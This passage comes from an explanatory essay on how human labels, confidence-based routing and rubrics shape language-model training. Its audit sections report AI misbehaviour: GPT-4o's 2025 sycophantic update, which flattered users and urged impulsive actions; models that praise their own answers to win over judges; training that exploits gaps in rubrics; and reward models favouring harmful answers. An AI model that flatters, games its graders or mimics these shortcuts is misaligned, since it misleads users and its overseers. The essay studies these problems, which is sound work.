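| The same, but people check 1,000 low-confidence pairs | 300 | 700 |
| The same, but people check 800 low-confidence and 200 high-confidence pairs | 250 | 750 |

Using only people would give the developer 1,100 correct labels and leave 8,900 pairs unlabeled. Having people check the low-confidence pairs corrects three times as many errors as having them check pairs at random. With another $1,000, the developer could have people check every low-confidence pair, which would leave the 400 errors among the high-confidence pairs.

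A developer pays about $20 in human labels for each error it finds among the high-confidence pairs, compared with about $3 among the low-confidence pairs. A developer that wants to correct as many errors as possible would therefore never check the high-confidence pairs, and would never learn that their error rate is 5%. Under the third plan, the developer checks 200 high-confidence labels at random and makes about 50 fewer corrections as a result. It would find around ten errors, enough to put the rate between about 2% and 8%.

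Real prices vary widely. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues estimate between 10 and 70 cents per annotated pair. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) put the price of GPT-6 Astra at about 1.2 cents per judgment. Cheaper human labels would let the developer check more pairs, but they would not change where the errors are.

The developer may also have to decide what to ask people for. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between asking people for correct answers and asking them to choose between AI outputs.

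### Errors that never reach a person

The invented figure of 400 confident errors is 40% of the total, which is realistic. Li and colleagues asked leading models to judge pairs of responses and state how confident they were. On RewardBench, GPT-6 Astra stated a confidence of at least 90% in 41% of its errors. On JudgeBench, a harder test of correctness, the share was 25%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53% on RewardBench and 68% on JudgeBench. A developer that sent people only the verdicts with less than 90% confidence would miss all of these errors.

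GPT-6's confident verdicts were still usually right, with error rates of 3.5% on RewardBench and 2.0% on JudgeBench. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. In a test of factual accuracy, a person reviewed 26 items on which GPT-6 and another judge had both disagreed with the official label, and found that the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them.

A model's confidence can also be unreliable across a whole type of task. When Li and colleagues asked models whether general prose contained false claims, without giving them a reference text, GPT-5.4 matched the human labels only 56% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would match about 50%. Its average confidence was 96%, so a router that relied on confidence would have sent almost none of these items to people.

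Asking a second model does not help much, because models tend to share errors, including confident ones. In Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, several models judged the same responses against written criteria. When one judge, Jev, was wrong with high confidence, the other models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For another judge, the rate of shared errors was 86.5%.

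In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model learns from a limited set of human labels and labels the remaining pairs, and its more confident labels count for more in training. The paper reports that this works well with human labels on only 20% of the data. Weighting labels by confidence reduces the influence of guesses but increases the influence of any confident mistakes.

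Random checks offer better protection against misplaced model confidence. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a fast model label the items with the least uncertainty, a slower reasoning model label those in the middle, and people label the rest. To set the two cutoffs, the method collects human labels on a random sample, including items on which the models are confident. It then picks the cheapest cutoffs that keep a cautious estimate of the error rate below a chosen limit. If a model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, errors would show up in the sample and the method would send more items to people.

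This method cut the cost of labeling 500 competition math problems by 78.5% compared with having people label everything, while keeping the error rate below 5%. The guarantee treats the human label as correct and covers only the average error rate, so it could hold even if the models mislabeled every question about overdoses.

Ding and colleagues try to find confident errors before anyone has labeled them, and to find out whose preferences they misrepresent. A small model predicts what each of many different users would choose, and three larger models make the same predictions. Let p be the small model's probability that a user chooses response A, and m the larger models' average. The method sends a pair to a person if the expected squared error of the small model's prediction is large:

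expected error = m × (1 − p)² + (1 − m) × p²

Suppose the small model gives the nurse a 10% chance of choosing the answer with the warning, and the larger models give her a 70% chance. The expected squared error is 0.57. For a pair that the small model rates at 50%, it is 0.25, whatever the larger models predict. This method would therefore ask about the nurse's pair first, while a method based only on the small model's uncertainty would start with the other pair.

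With human labels on 20% of the pairs, the method recovered 75–86% of the improvement from having people label every pair. Selecting pairs by the small model's uncertainty recovered 40–49%. The difference was greater for the 10% of users whose preferences the labels represented worst. On a 100-point measure of label quality, selecting by uncertainty raised these users' average by at most 0.6 points over random selection, while the method raised it by about 5.

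The users in this experiment were invented characters with synthetic preferences, and the "human" labels came from the dataset. Real people may be harder for the larger models to predict. The method also works only where the larger models avoid the small model's mistakes, and Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that they often would not. If the larger models do avoid those mistakes, a developer might get much of the benefit by using their predictions as labels.

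### Whether the remaining labels were labor

Even if 20,000 choices can replace 200,000, the other 180,000 may still contain judgment, because some labels are redundant only in that they repeat the same judgment. Suppose 200 nurses answer similar overdose questions and all choose the warning. A reward model might learn this preference from the first 20. The other 180 nurses drew on the same experience and values, and their labels are only labor because the developer already has the first 20. The model could have learned the same preference from any 20 of them if the developer had asked them first.

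Labels can also look redundant because of what researchers measure. A win rate depends on which response most people prefer, so more labels on the same pair rarely change it. But those labels would show whether people split 95 to 5 or 55 to 45. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that developers lose this information when they filter out pairs with high disagreement. A developer might want it, for example, to decide whether the chatbot should ask the frightened woman how much detail she wants.

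Uncertainty measures what is difficult for a particular model, so the pairs that reach people are also not necessarily the ones that need judgment. When HyPAC sends a hard math problem to a person, the answer is either right or wrong, and a better model could do the work. A model that has learned mainly from crowdworkers might confidently choose the reassuring response to the woman who took a double dose, and the router would then treat that pair as easy and not send it to a nurse.

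Whoever sets up the router also makes judgments that don't appear in any label. Ding and colleagues' method lets a developer give some users' preferences extra weight. When the researchers doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the users, more than a third of the human labels went to that group. Its preferences became much better represented, but average representation fell both for all users and for those whom the labels already represented worst.

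## Experiments on who writes the grading criteria

An annotator who chooses Answer A for the frightened woman gives the developer one label about two texts. If she instead lists what any good answer needs, a model can use her list to grade thousands of answers, including ones written later. Developers increasingly train models on such lists, called rubrics, when a request is too open-ended for a program to check the response. The annotator then supplies the grading criteria, which raises the question of whether a model could write those too.

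### From written criteria to a reward

In this kind of training, a response either meets or fails each criterion. The criteria have weights, which are positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault. The principles in Constitutional AI applied to every prompt, but these rubrics usually belong to a single prompt. A model judge marks each criterion, and the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria the response meets) / (sum of the positive weights)

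A short rubric for the painkiller question, with invented weights, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct daily maximum | +10 | met | met |
| Describes the signs of liver damage | +6 | met | not met |
| Reassures her that the mistake is common | +4 | not met | met |
| Asks whether she has taken anything else with the same ingredient | +5 | not met | not met |
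| Tells her to take another dose tonight | −10 | not met | not met |

The positive weights add up to 25, so Answer A scores 16/25, or 0.64, and Answer B scores 14/25, or 0.56. During training, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the group consists of A, B and a third answer that meets all four positive criteria and scores 1.00. The average is 0.73, so training makes both A and B less likely.

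A rubric lets the annotator request the question about other medicines before any model's answer has included it, which she can't do by choosing between A and B. The weights also record how much importance she gives a warning relative to reassurance. If she swapped the weights of 6 and 4, Answer B would win by the same margin.

Applying precise criteria is almost pure labor. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses factual criteria such as computed values and required fields. Its three human experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and a model grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. The physicians who applied HealthBench's criteria agreed far less often. A marker can fairly easily check whether a response "describes the signs of liver damage", but has to decide what counts as reassurance before marking "reassures her".

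### Training on human-written and model-written rubrics

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who writes the rubric. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells human-annotated data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 everyday prompts, and separately on 1,864 science and math problems. People had written about 10 criteria for each everyday prompt and 18 for each problem.

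One version of the model trained on these human-written rubrics and another on rubrics written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model. A third trained without rubrics, using an overall score that o3-mini gave each response. The first five rows of the table are for training on everyday prompts and the last four for training on problems. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Judge's score only | Model-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics | Human-written, plus criteria added in training |
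|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New everyday prompts, rubric score | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| New everyday prompts, win rate | 39.0 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| New problems, rubric score | 33.6 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
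| New problems, win rate | 31.9 | 44.0 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 56.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 34.7 | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

Human-written rubrics did better than model-written ones on seven of the nine measures. The differences on the other two are tiny, and the 0.4-point gap on GPQA Diamond is less than one question out of 198. Some of the seven leads are also doubtful. Responses to new prompts were scored on criteria written by the same project's annotators, which favors a model trained on those annotators' rubrics. The 6.9-point lead on AlpacaEval disappears after adjusting for length, so it probably came from longer answers. The remaining leads on public benchmarks are below one point.

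The last column shows the paper's main proposal, adding criteria during training. Annotators tend to describe what a good response contains, and they cannot foresee every fault that training will produce. Rezaei and colleagues mention models that learned to praise their own answers as relevant, which can persuade a judge that the answers are relevant. A criterion against self-praise would help, but few people would think to write one in advance.

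In the new method, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses to each prompt. One response in each pair comes from the current model and the other from an earlier version. The method then works as follows:

1. o3-mini lists differences between the responses that the existing rubric does not cover.
2. It turns these differences into new criteria with weights.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
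4. The judge marks responses on the old and new criteria together.

As with preference labels, comparing two responses makes writing criteria easier. The trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 56.5% when o3-mini derived new criteria from pairs of responses and 51.1% when it derived them from single responses.

On four of the five measures from public benchmarks, these additions helped more than replacing the model-written rubrics with human-written ones. The human contribution therefore seems less decisive than it does in the comparison of rubric writers alone. However, none of the reported models used model-written rubrics with these additions, so it is unclear whether people needed to write the original criteria.

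### What models leave out

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured rubric quality more directly, by asking model judges to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.1 was right 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with its own rubric and 82.9% with one written by people. Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with the judges' own. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human-written criteria per pair, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

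The model-written rubrics often left out requirements that the user had not stated. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge rejected the response that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

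The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose difficult pairs, such as those where the worse response was longer or sounded more confident. But the annotators wrote their criteria without seeing either response, so they were not simply describing the better one.

HealthBench allows a similar comparison for medicine. Physicians wrote its criteria separately for each conversation, with weights from −10 to +10. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, write rubrics for the same conversations. In one conversation, a woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit asked what to do about complications.

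The physicians' 14 criteria included arranging transport, whether by ambulance, with local help or privately, and raising the hips if the umbilical cord slipped out first. They took 10 points off for recommending maneuvers that a woman in labor could not perform on herself. The model's 10 criteria mentioned urgent transfer and a few danger signs, but the rest was general advice, such as acknowledging uncertainty "where appropriate".

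In half of its criteria, the model also described good behavior but mistakenly gave it a negative weight, such as −5 for avoiding home treatment without professional care. A judge that applied that criterion literally would penalize a safe answer. Part of the gap between the physicians' rubric and the model's therefore came from faulty labor, which a stronger model or a simple check could correct.

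Dhole and Agichtein then showed the model physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar questions in a training set. Its rubrics became more specific but more repetitive. The rank correlation between scores under its rubrics and scores under the physicians' rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Randomly chosen examples raised it only to 0.47, so the model learned more than the format from the similar ones. A model can partly reuse the criteria physicians wrote for one emergency when it writes criteria for another.

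Rubrics written by stronger models still miss much of what physicians ask for. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.6-Terra's responses to 105 HealthBench questions. They had the same model edit each response until it met every criterion in a model-written rubric, and checked how many of the physicians' previously unmet criteria the edited response met. The net gain was 11% of those criteria with rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and about zero with rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B.

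Edits that made a response fail the model-written rubric had a much larger effect, causing it to fail 55–70% of the physicians' criteria it had previously met. Model-written rubrics may therefore be good for detecting when a chatbot gets worse, but they are weak guides to making a good one better. A developer who only checked whether the two kinds of rubric gave similar scores could miss this difference.

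Meeting all of the physicians' criteria barely improved scores on the models' rubrics either, so each set contains criteria that the other lacks. These results do not show that the physicians' criteria are better. To judge that, someone would have to decide which of the unshared criteria matter to patients.

The text given to a model can also omit the purpose of an assessment. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), human-written rubrics for one set of student answers counted the scientific questions each student raised, while model-written rubrics rewarded depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. The model could not have known that the original assessors wanted a different standard, though its own may sound better.

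### Rubrics made without human labels

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tried to improve model-written rubrics without human labels. They work at Handshake AI, a company that sells expert data. Their system has a model draft five rubrics for a prompt and tests them on responses from a strong model and a weak one. It keeps the rubric whose criteria best separate the strong model's responses from the weak model's.

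The system then looks for gaps in the rubric. It writes a deliberately bad response that the rubric might fail to penalize, has another model find the faults, and adds criteria for them. It also writes a response that meets every existing criterion and checks what is still missing. Finally, it removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

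After two rounds, the rank correlation with expert-written rubrics averaged 0.43 across four benchmarks and was 0.39 on HealthBench alone. The best alternative averaged 0.39 across the four. These correlations are modest, since a perfect match would score 1. In a training experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20.5% higher on physicians' criteria than before training, and 4.5% higher than the same model trained on the best alternative rubrics.

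This gain seems to conflict with the results of Skalnes and colleagues, but they edited responses from a much stronger model. A small model probably makes many basic mistakes that any sensible rubric would catch. Once it stops making them, the criteria that only physicians think of may matter more.

Handshake's experiment did not include a model trained on the physicians' own rubrics, so it cannot show how much of those rubrics' value the automatic ones captured. The system needed no human labels, but it did use expert judgment. For HealthBench, it received a physician's example answer to each question, and for a benchmark in finance and law, it received experts' step-by-step reasoning.

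Its test for useful criteria also assumes that the stronger model's responses are better, so it can reward that model's bad habits, as can the rule of always preferring the larger model's answer. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics. A company that sells expert work would benefit from this advice, but the moderate correlations also support it.

### Learning criteria from expert examples

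Experts may also show what they value through their own work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a 2026 study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section from published computer science papers and had models write a replacement of similar length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replacements against the originals. Without a rubric, they preferred the model's version in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With model-written rubrics, they scored the model's version higher every time.

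The initial rubrics listed the paper's main claims, methods and results and rewarded a section for covering them. A model could score well by condensing the whole paper into its introduction, while the human author lost points for deliberately leaving out details.

Li and colleagues asked a model, rather than experts, to improve the criteria. They gave it the instructions for writing rubrics, along with cases in which the human original had scored lower than a model's version, and had it revise the instructions. The model used eight papers to make the revisions, and the researchers tested the results on five others. The human sections trailed the models' by 4.2 points at first but led by 2.8 after five rounds. The revised rubrics rewarded selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

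This method can favor human writing for superficial reasons, since the revisions aim to make human text win. Two results suggest that the preference was not only superficial. The lead held on papers the model had not used for its revisions, and it was larger for human papers the researchers had classed as high quality (1.39 points over GPT-5.6) than for those classed as low quality (0.37).

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics, repeating the procedure for stories and Wikipedia articles. On a scale where the human text scores 10, with GPT-5.6 as the judge, the results were:

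| Writing task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

In blind comparisons, people preferred the trained model's paper sections to the original model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. The tests were small, and the researchers did the judging themselves. For the paper sections, they used their own published work, on which they are experts. They suspect that Wikipedia writing improved least because the judge used in training was too weak to apply the rubrics well.

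For this kind of writing, published texts already contained expert judgment, and a model could turn much of it into criteria. The method depends on examples better than what models produce. For the painkiller question, a developer would need a collection of excellent replies to frightened patients, and someone would have to recognize which replies were excellent.

### What a rubric leaves out

Even answers written by experts can score poorly on criteria written by experts. Dhole and Agichtein had a model mark physicians' answers to HealthBench questions, and the answers earned about 37% of the available points on average. Skalnes and colleagues found that physicians' answers scored higher than deliberately bad ones on physicians' rubrics only around 60% of the time. The physicians may have written their answers in a hurry, or they may have listed everything worth mentioning when they wrote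 criteria but left most of it out when they wrote to a patient. Knowing what to omit is part of their expertise, and it is hard to put in a checklist.

Some differences in quality may be impossible to capture in written criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six model judges mark answers from six writers. On questions with an official answer, the judges separated the writers just as well when given only that answer, without the criteria. On essays, they gave all six writers nearly the same marks, even with a 26-level rubric. The essays may have been equally good, but if they were not, the detailed rubric did not help the judges tell them apart.

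Adding up weights is also a crude way to handle trade-offs. Under the painkiller rubric, an answer that gets the daily maximum wrong but meets the other three positive criteria scores 15/25, or 0.60, which is higher than the score for Answer B, which has the dose right. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) gives a similar case, in which an AI agent scores 5, 5 and 1 out of 5 on three qualities and still passes with a weighted average of 3.8. It proposes setting a minimum score for each quality. A minimum for the dose would fix the painkiller rubric, but someone has to decide which criteria are important enough to need one.

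Judges can also change priorities while grading. In *RubricBench*, one task required both a real football player and a screenplay format. The judge marked a response with a fictional player as failing a requirement, but still chose it because it met four of the five criteria. In another case, both responses met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration outside the rubric. Even with human-written rubrics, the best judge picked the right response only about 85% of the time.

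Training can exploit whatever a rubric does not mention. In the story experiment, human authors averaged 17 words per sentence. The Qwen model averaged 13 before training on the new rubrics and 27 after. Li and colleagues reduced its average to 20 by adding a program that compared sentence length and similar features with the human text. This fix required them to notice the problem and be able to measure it.

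Rezaei and colleagues proved that when a rubric leaves out criteria, the resulting error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Forgetting a minor criterion therefore does limited harm. But nobody can calculate the limit for a real rubric, because that would require knowing the weights of criteria that nobody has thought of.

### Whether experts would write the same rubric

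If the judgment is in the rubric, it matters which expert writes it. Researchers have compared experts who apply the same criteria, but no published study seems to have measured how much experts agree when they independently write rubrics for the same task.

In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in finance and law, a second expert agreed with 93.9% of the first expert's criteria. But approving someone else's list is much easier than producing the same one. An expert might agree with every line of the painkiller rubric even if they would not have thought to ask about other medicines.

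Some indirect evidence suggests that rubrics written independently would differ. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. Others, such as those on communication and safety, recur often enough that a model could probably learn to supply them. Two physicians have more room to differ on criteria specific to one case, although they should agree on those that name the right drug or laboratory threshold.

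In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model wrote three rubrics for each coding task. The three averaged almost the same length, about 10 criteria, but switching rubrics changed a submission's score about four times as much as judging it again with the same rubric. If human experts differ in a similar way, a developer who checks only how consistently a judge applies one rubric misses the larger source of variation.

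People who agree on a rubric may still apply it differently. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded students' research proposals on the same 36 written criteria, after training on how to apply them. They agreed least on criteria about content, such as motivation and methodology.

*RubricBench* could have supplied the missing measurement, because two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each task. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping only the criteria that had consensus and removing any that seemed subjective. The large advantage of human rubrics in that study therefore comes from requirements that people agree on. If one annotator required a warning about liver damage and the other left it out to spare the woman a sleepless night, this procedure would probably drop the criterion, and the final rubric would omit the part of the question that most needs judgment.

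## Audits of trained models: which annotator habits they pick up

Written criteria can leave out part of an annotator's judgment. Preference labels can also include things that nobody intended. An annotator who is tired or unsure may choose an answer because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with the user, since these features are easier to see than accuracy. If many annotators take the same shortcut, the trained model can learn it.

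### From a shortcut to a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. First, annotators choose agreeing answers a little too often. The reward model only has to predict their choices, so it learns to score agreement higher. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the ideal case, this last step follows a simple rule:

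new probability of a response = old probability × exp(s × score) / constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and s measures how strongly the training pushes the model. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model increases s.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time, a score gap of 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Training raises agreement to 34% if s is 1, 54% if s is 5, and 76% if s is 10. A slight lean among annotators can therefore become the model's usual behavior. The effect is smaller if the starting model is already sure of its answer. With s at 10, a model that agrees 1% of the time would rise to only 7%.

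Training on a reward model can increase agreement even if the model scores corrections higher on average. Suppose it gives a score of 0.5 to every correction, 0 to nine in ten agreeing answers, and 3 to the tenth, which is unusually charming. Agreeing answers then average 0.3, so very gentle training slightly reduces agreement. With stronger training (s = 1), the charming answers become much more common, and agreement rises from 30% to 43%.

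Shapira and colleagues found that such score gaps were common and shifted the model's behavior in every configuration they tried. Geng and colleagues' model that turned almost every word into a heading is an extreme example of such amplification.

It is harder to trace a trait in a real chatbot back to annotators. If chosen answers are longer than rejected ones, annotators may like length itself or the extra information. If a model becomes wordier after training, another part of the training may be the cause. The strongest evidence comes from changing the labels, retraining the model and checking whether the trait changes, but most audits only look for correlations.

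### Length, formatting and confident tone

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that most of the improvement in reward scores came from longer outputs. Hauptvogel and colleagues also analyzed two datasets labeled by people and two labeled by GPT-4, and found that the chosen responses were longer on average in all four.

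This pattern was much stronger in some datasets than in others. A rule that picks the longer response matched almost 70% of the human labels in MT-Bench, whose annotators were mostly graduate students with relevant expertise. The same rule matched only 52% in Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which crowdworkers labeled. Neither figure shows that annotators took a shortcut. In the painkiller comparison, Answer A would probably be longer because it describes the signs of liver damage, and the nurse would choose it for that description.

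Later work therefore compares responses while holding length constant. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, also wanted to find preferences that nobody had thought to test for. They examined seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, in three steps:

1. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such numbers down into separate features, then learned 32 recurring differences for each dataset. About four of these appear in a typical pair.
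2. A language model looked at examples and described each feature in words.
3. The researchers estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning against another of the same length.

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), instead prompts a language model to derive written principles from the labels. Movva and colleagues' method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. The table gives some of them, in percentage points:

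| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| hh-rlhf | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
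| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

People tended to prefer confident answers in hh-rlhf and on Reddit, but not in PRISM, where conversations often covered contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Movva and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that training on hh-rlhf makes models more overconfident. A reward model trained on these labels could also learn to give a lower score to a reply that asks the frightened woman whether she has taken anything else.

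Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the sustainability result, because three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. Annotators could reasonably reject answers that raised it, but a reward model could learn from those choices to penalize the topic even where it is relevant.

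Movva and colleagues stress that these are correlations, but they have some evidence that annotators were aware of the features. When annotators had explained their choice in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature present in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen absent features. This makes it harder to call every such preference a habit. Someone who picks a list because lists are easier to read has made a judgment about presentation, even if the label looks the same as a careless one. Annotators also disagree about presentation. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points cut a response's win rate by 48 points, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

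### Agreeing with the user

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

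An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest correction scores 1 point above flattery on the primary signal but 2 points below it in user ratings. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the correction leads by 0.7 points. If they count for 40%, flattery leads by 0.2 points, so training favors flattery even though neither signal has changed.

User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, so it relied on the positive signals and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call". The expert testers contributed judgment in the sense that they noticed something none of the measurements covered. The user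 tests could hardly have corrected the training, because both relied on what users liked at the time.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ratings given on the spot are especially prone to this weakness. The woman who took a double dose might well give the reassuring answer a thumbs-up that night, before she could know whether the missing warning mattered.

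The case is weaker as evidence of cause, because OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, the update changed several things at once, and the company did not report retraining the model without the user ratings. Users also have different incentives from paid annotators. Still, the account fits the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe.

### Favored words

Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigates whether human feedback is the cause. Juzek and Ward had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from their halfway points. The abstracts dated from 2020, before chatbots were common. One version was trained only to continue text, while the other also went through preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first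 version's output and 51.4 times in the second's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. But the second version was also trained to follow instructions and use tools, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference labels.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They recruited 400 people from Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators. Participants compared abstracts of similar content and length, one of which had more of these words. After the researchers removed inattentive participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favored the version with more of them.

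The paper calls this preference highly significant, but the test it relies on treats every rating as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 of the same 30 pairs. The paper also fits a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which makes the result compatible with no preference.

"Nuanced" does not fit the theory well. Its use increased more than that of any other word, but the version with more favored words received only 46.6% of ratings when it included "nuanced". Participants may have come to associate the word with AI, as Juzek and Ward suspect. If the general preference is real, it may come from the participants' age or dialect, or from skimming unfamiliar text and treating certain words as a sign of quality. Only the last would be a shortcut. The researchers did not change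 any labels or retrain a model, so the link between annotators and favored words is plausible but unproven.

### Familiar phrasing

People tend to find familiar text easier to read, and therefore more convincing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this gives preference data a general bias toward typical text, which makes models repetitive. They tested the idea on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer that human annotators had rated equally correct. They measured how typical each response was by the probability that a language model without preference training assigned to it. Annotators rated the more typical responses as more helpful, and the result held with two language models.

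Responses matched on correctness can still differ in how good they are. A clumsy or confusing response is both less typical and less helpful, so part of the effect may reflect sound judgment about quality.

If the bias is real, its effect on training is easy to calculate. Let α be the weight that annotators give to typicality. Among equally good responses, training then gives

new probability = (old probability)^γ / constant, with γ = 1 + s × α

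where s again measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model knows three equally funny jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With γ at 2, it tells the first joke 66% of the time, and with γ at 5, 92% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would have this effect, because it would reproduce the annotators' bias faithfully.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how varied the poems of the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 were at different stages of training. On a scale where 100% means maximum variety, the score was 45.4% before imitation training, 20.8% after it and 10.8% after preference training. More than two-thirds of the loss came before any training on preference labels. Tülu 3's preference labels come largely from GPT-4o, so the second drop is weak evidence about the taste of human annotators, except perhaps indirectly, through what GPT-4o learned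 from them.

Imitation training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the texts it should match, and that training on examples can correct both too much variety and too little.

Much of the lost variety is also recoverable. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method works no better than simply asking for many answers, but with either method the model can still produce less typical ones. Preference training therefore appears to have changed which answer the model gives first.

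### What happens when researchers change the labels

Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users, who vote on responses to their own prompts, often preferred a harmful response to a refusal. A small reward model trained on their votes picked the right response on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. To test whether this preference caused the low score, the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 response pairs that showed it most strongly and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its other scores hardly changed.

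This ties the trait to particular labels, at least in a reward model. But the votes may not have been shortcuts, because someone who asks for something harmful has a clear reason to prefer getting it to being refused. The researchers replaced the users' judgment with their own when they reversed these votes. In Coyne's terms, they treated the labels as an extension of the developer's policy.

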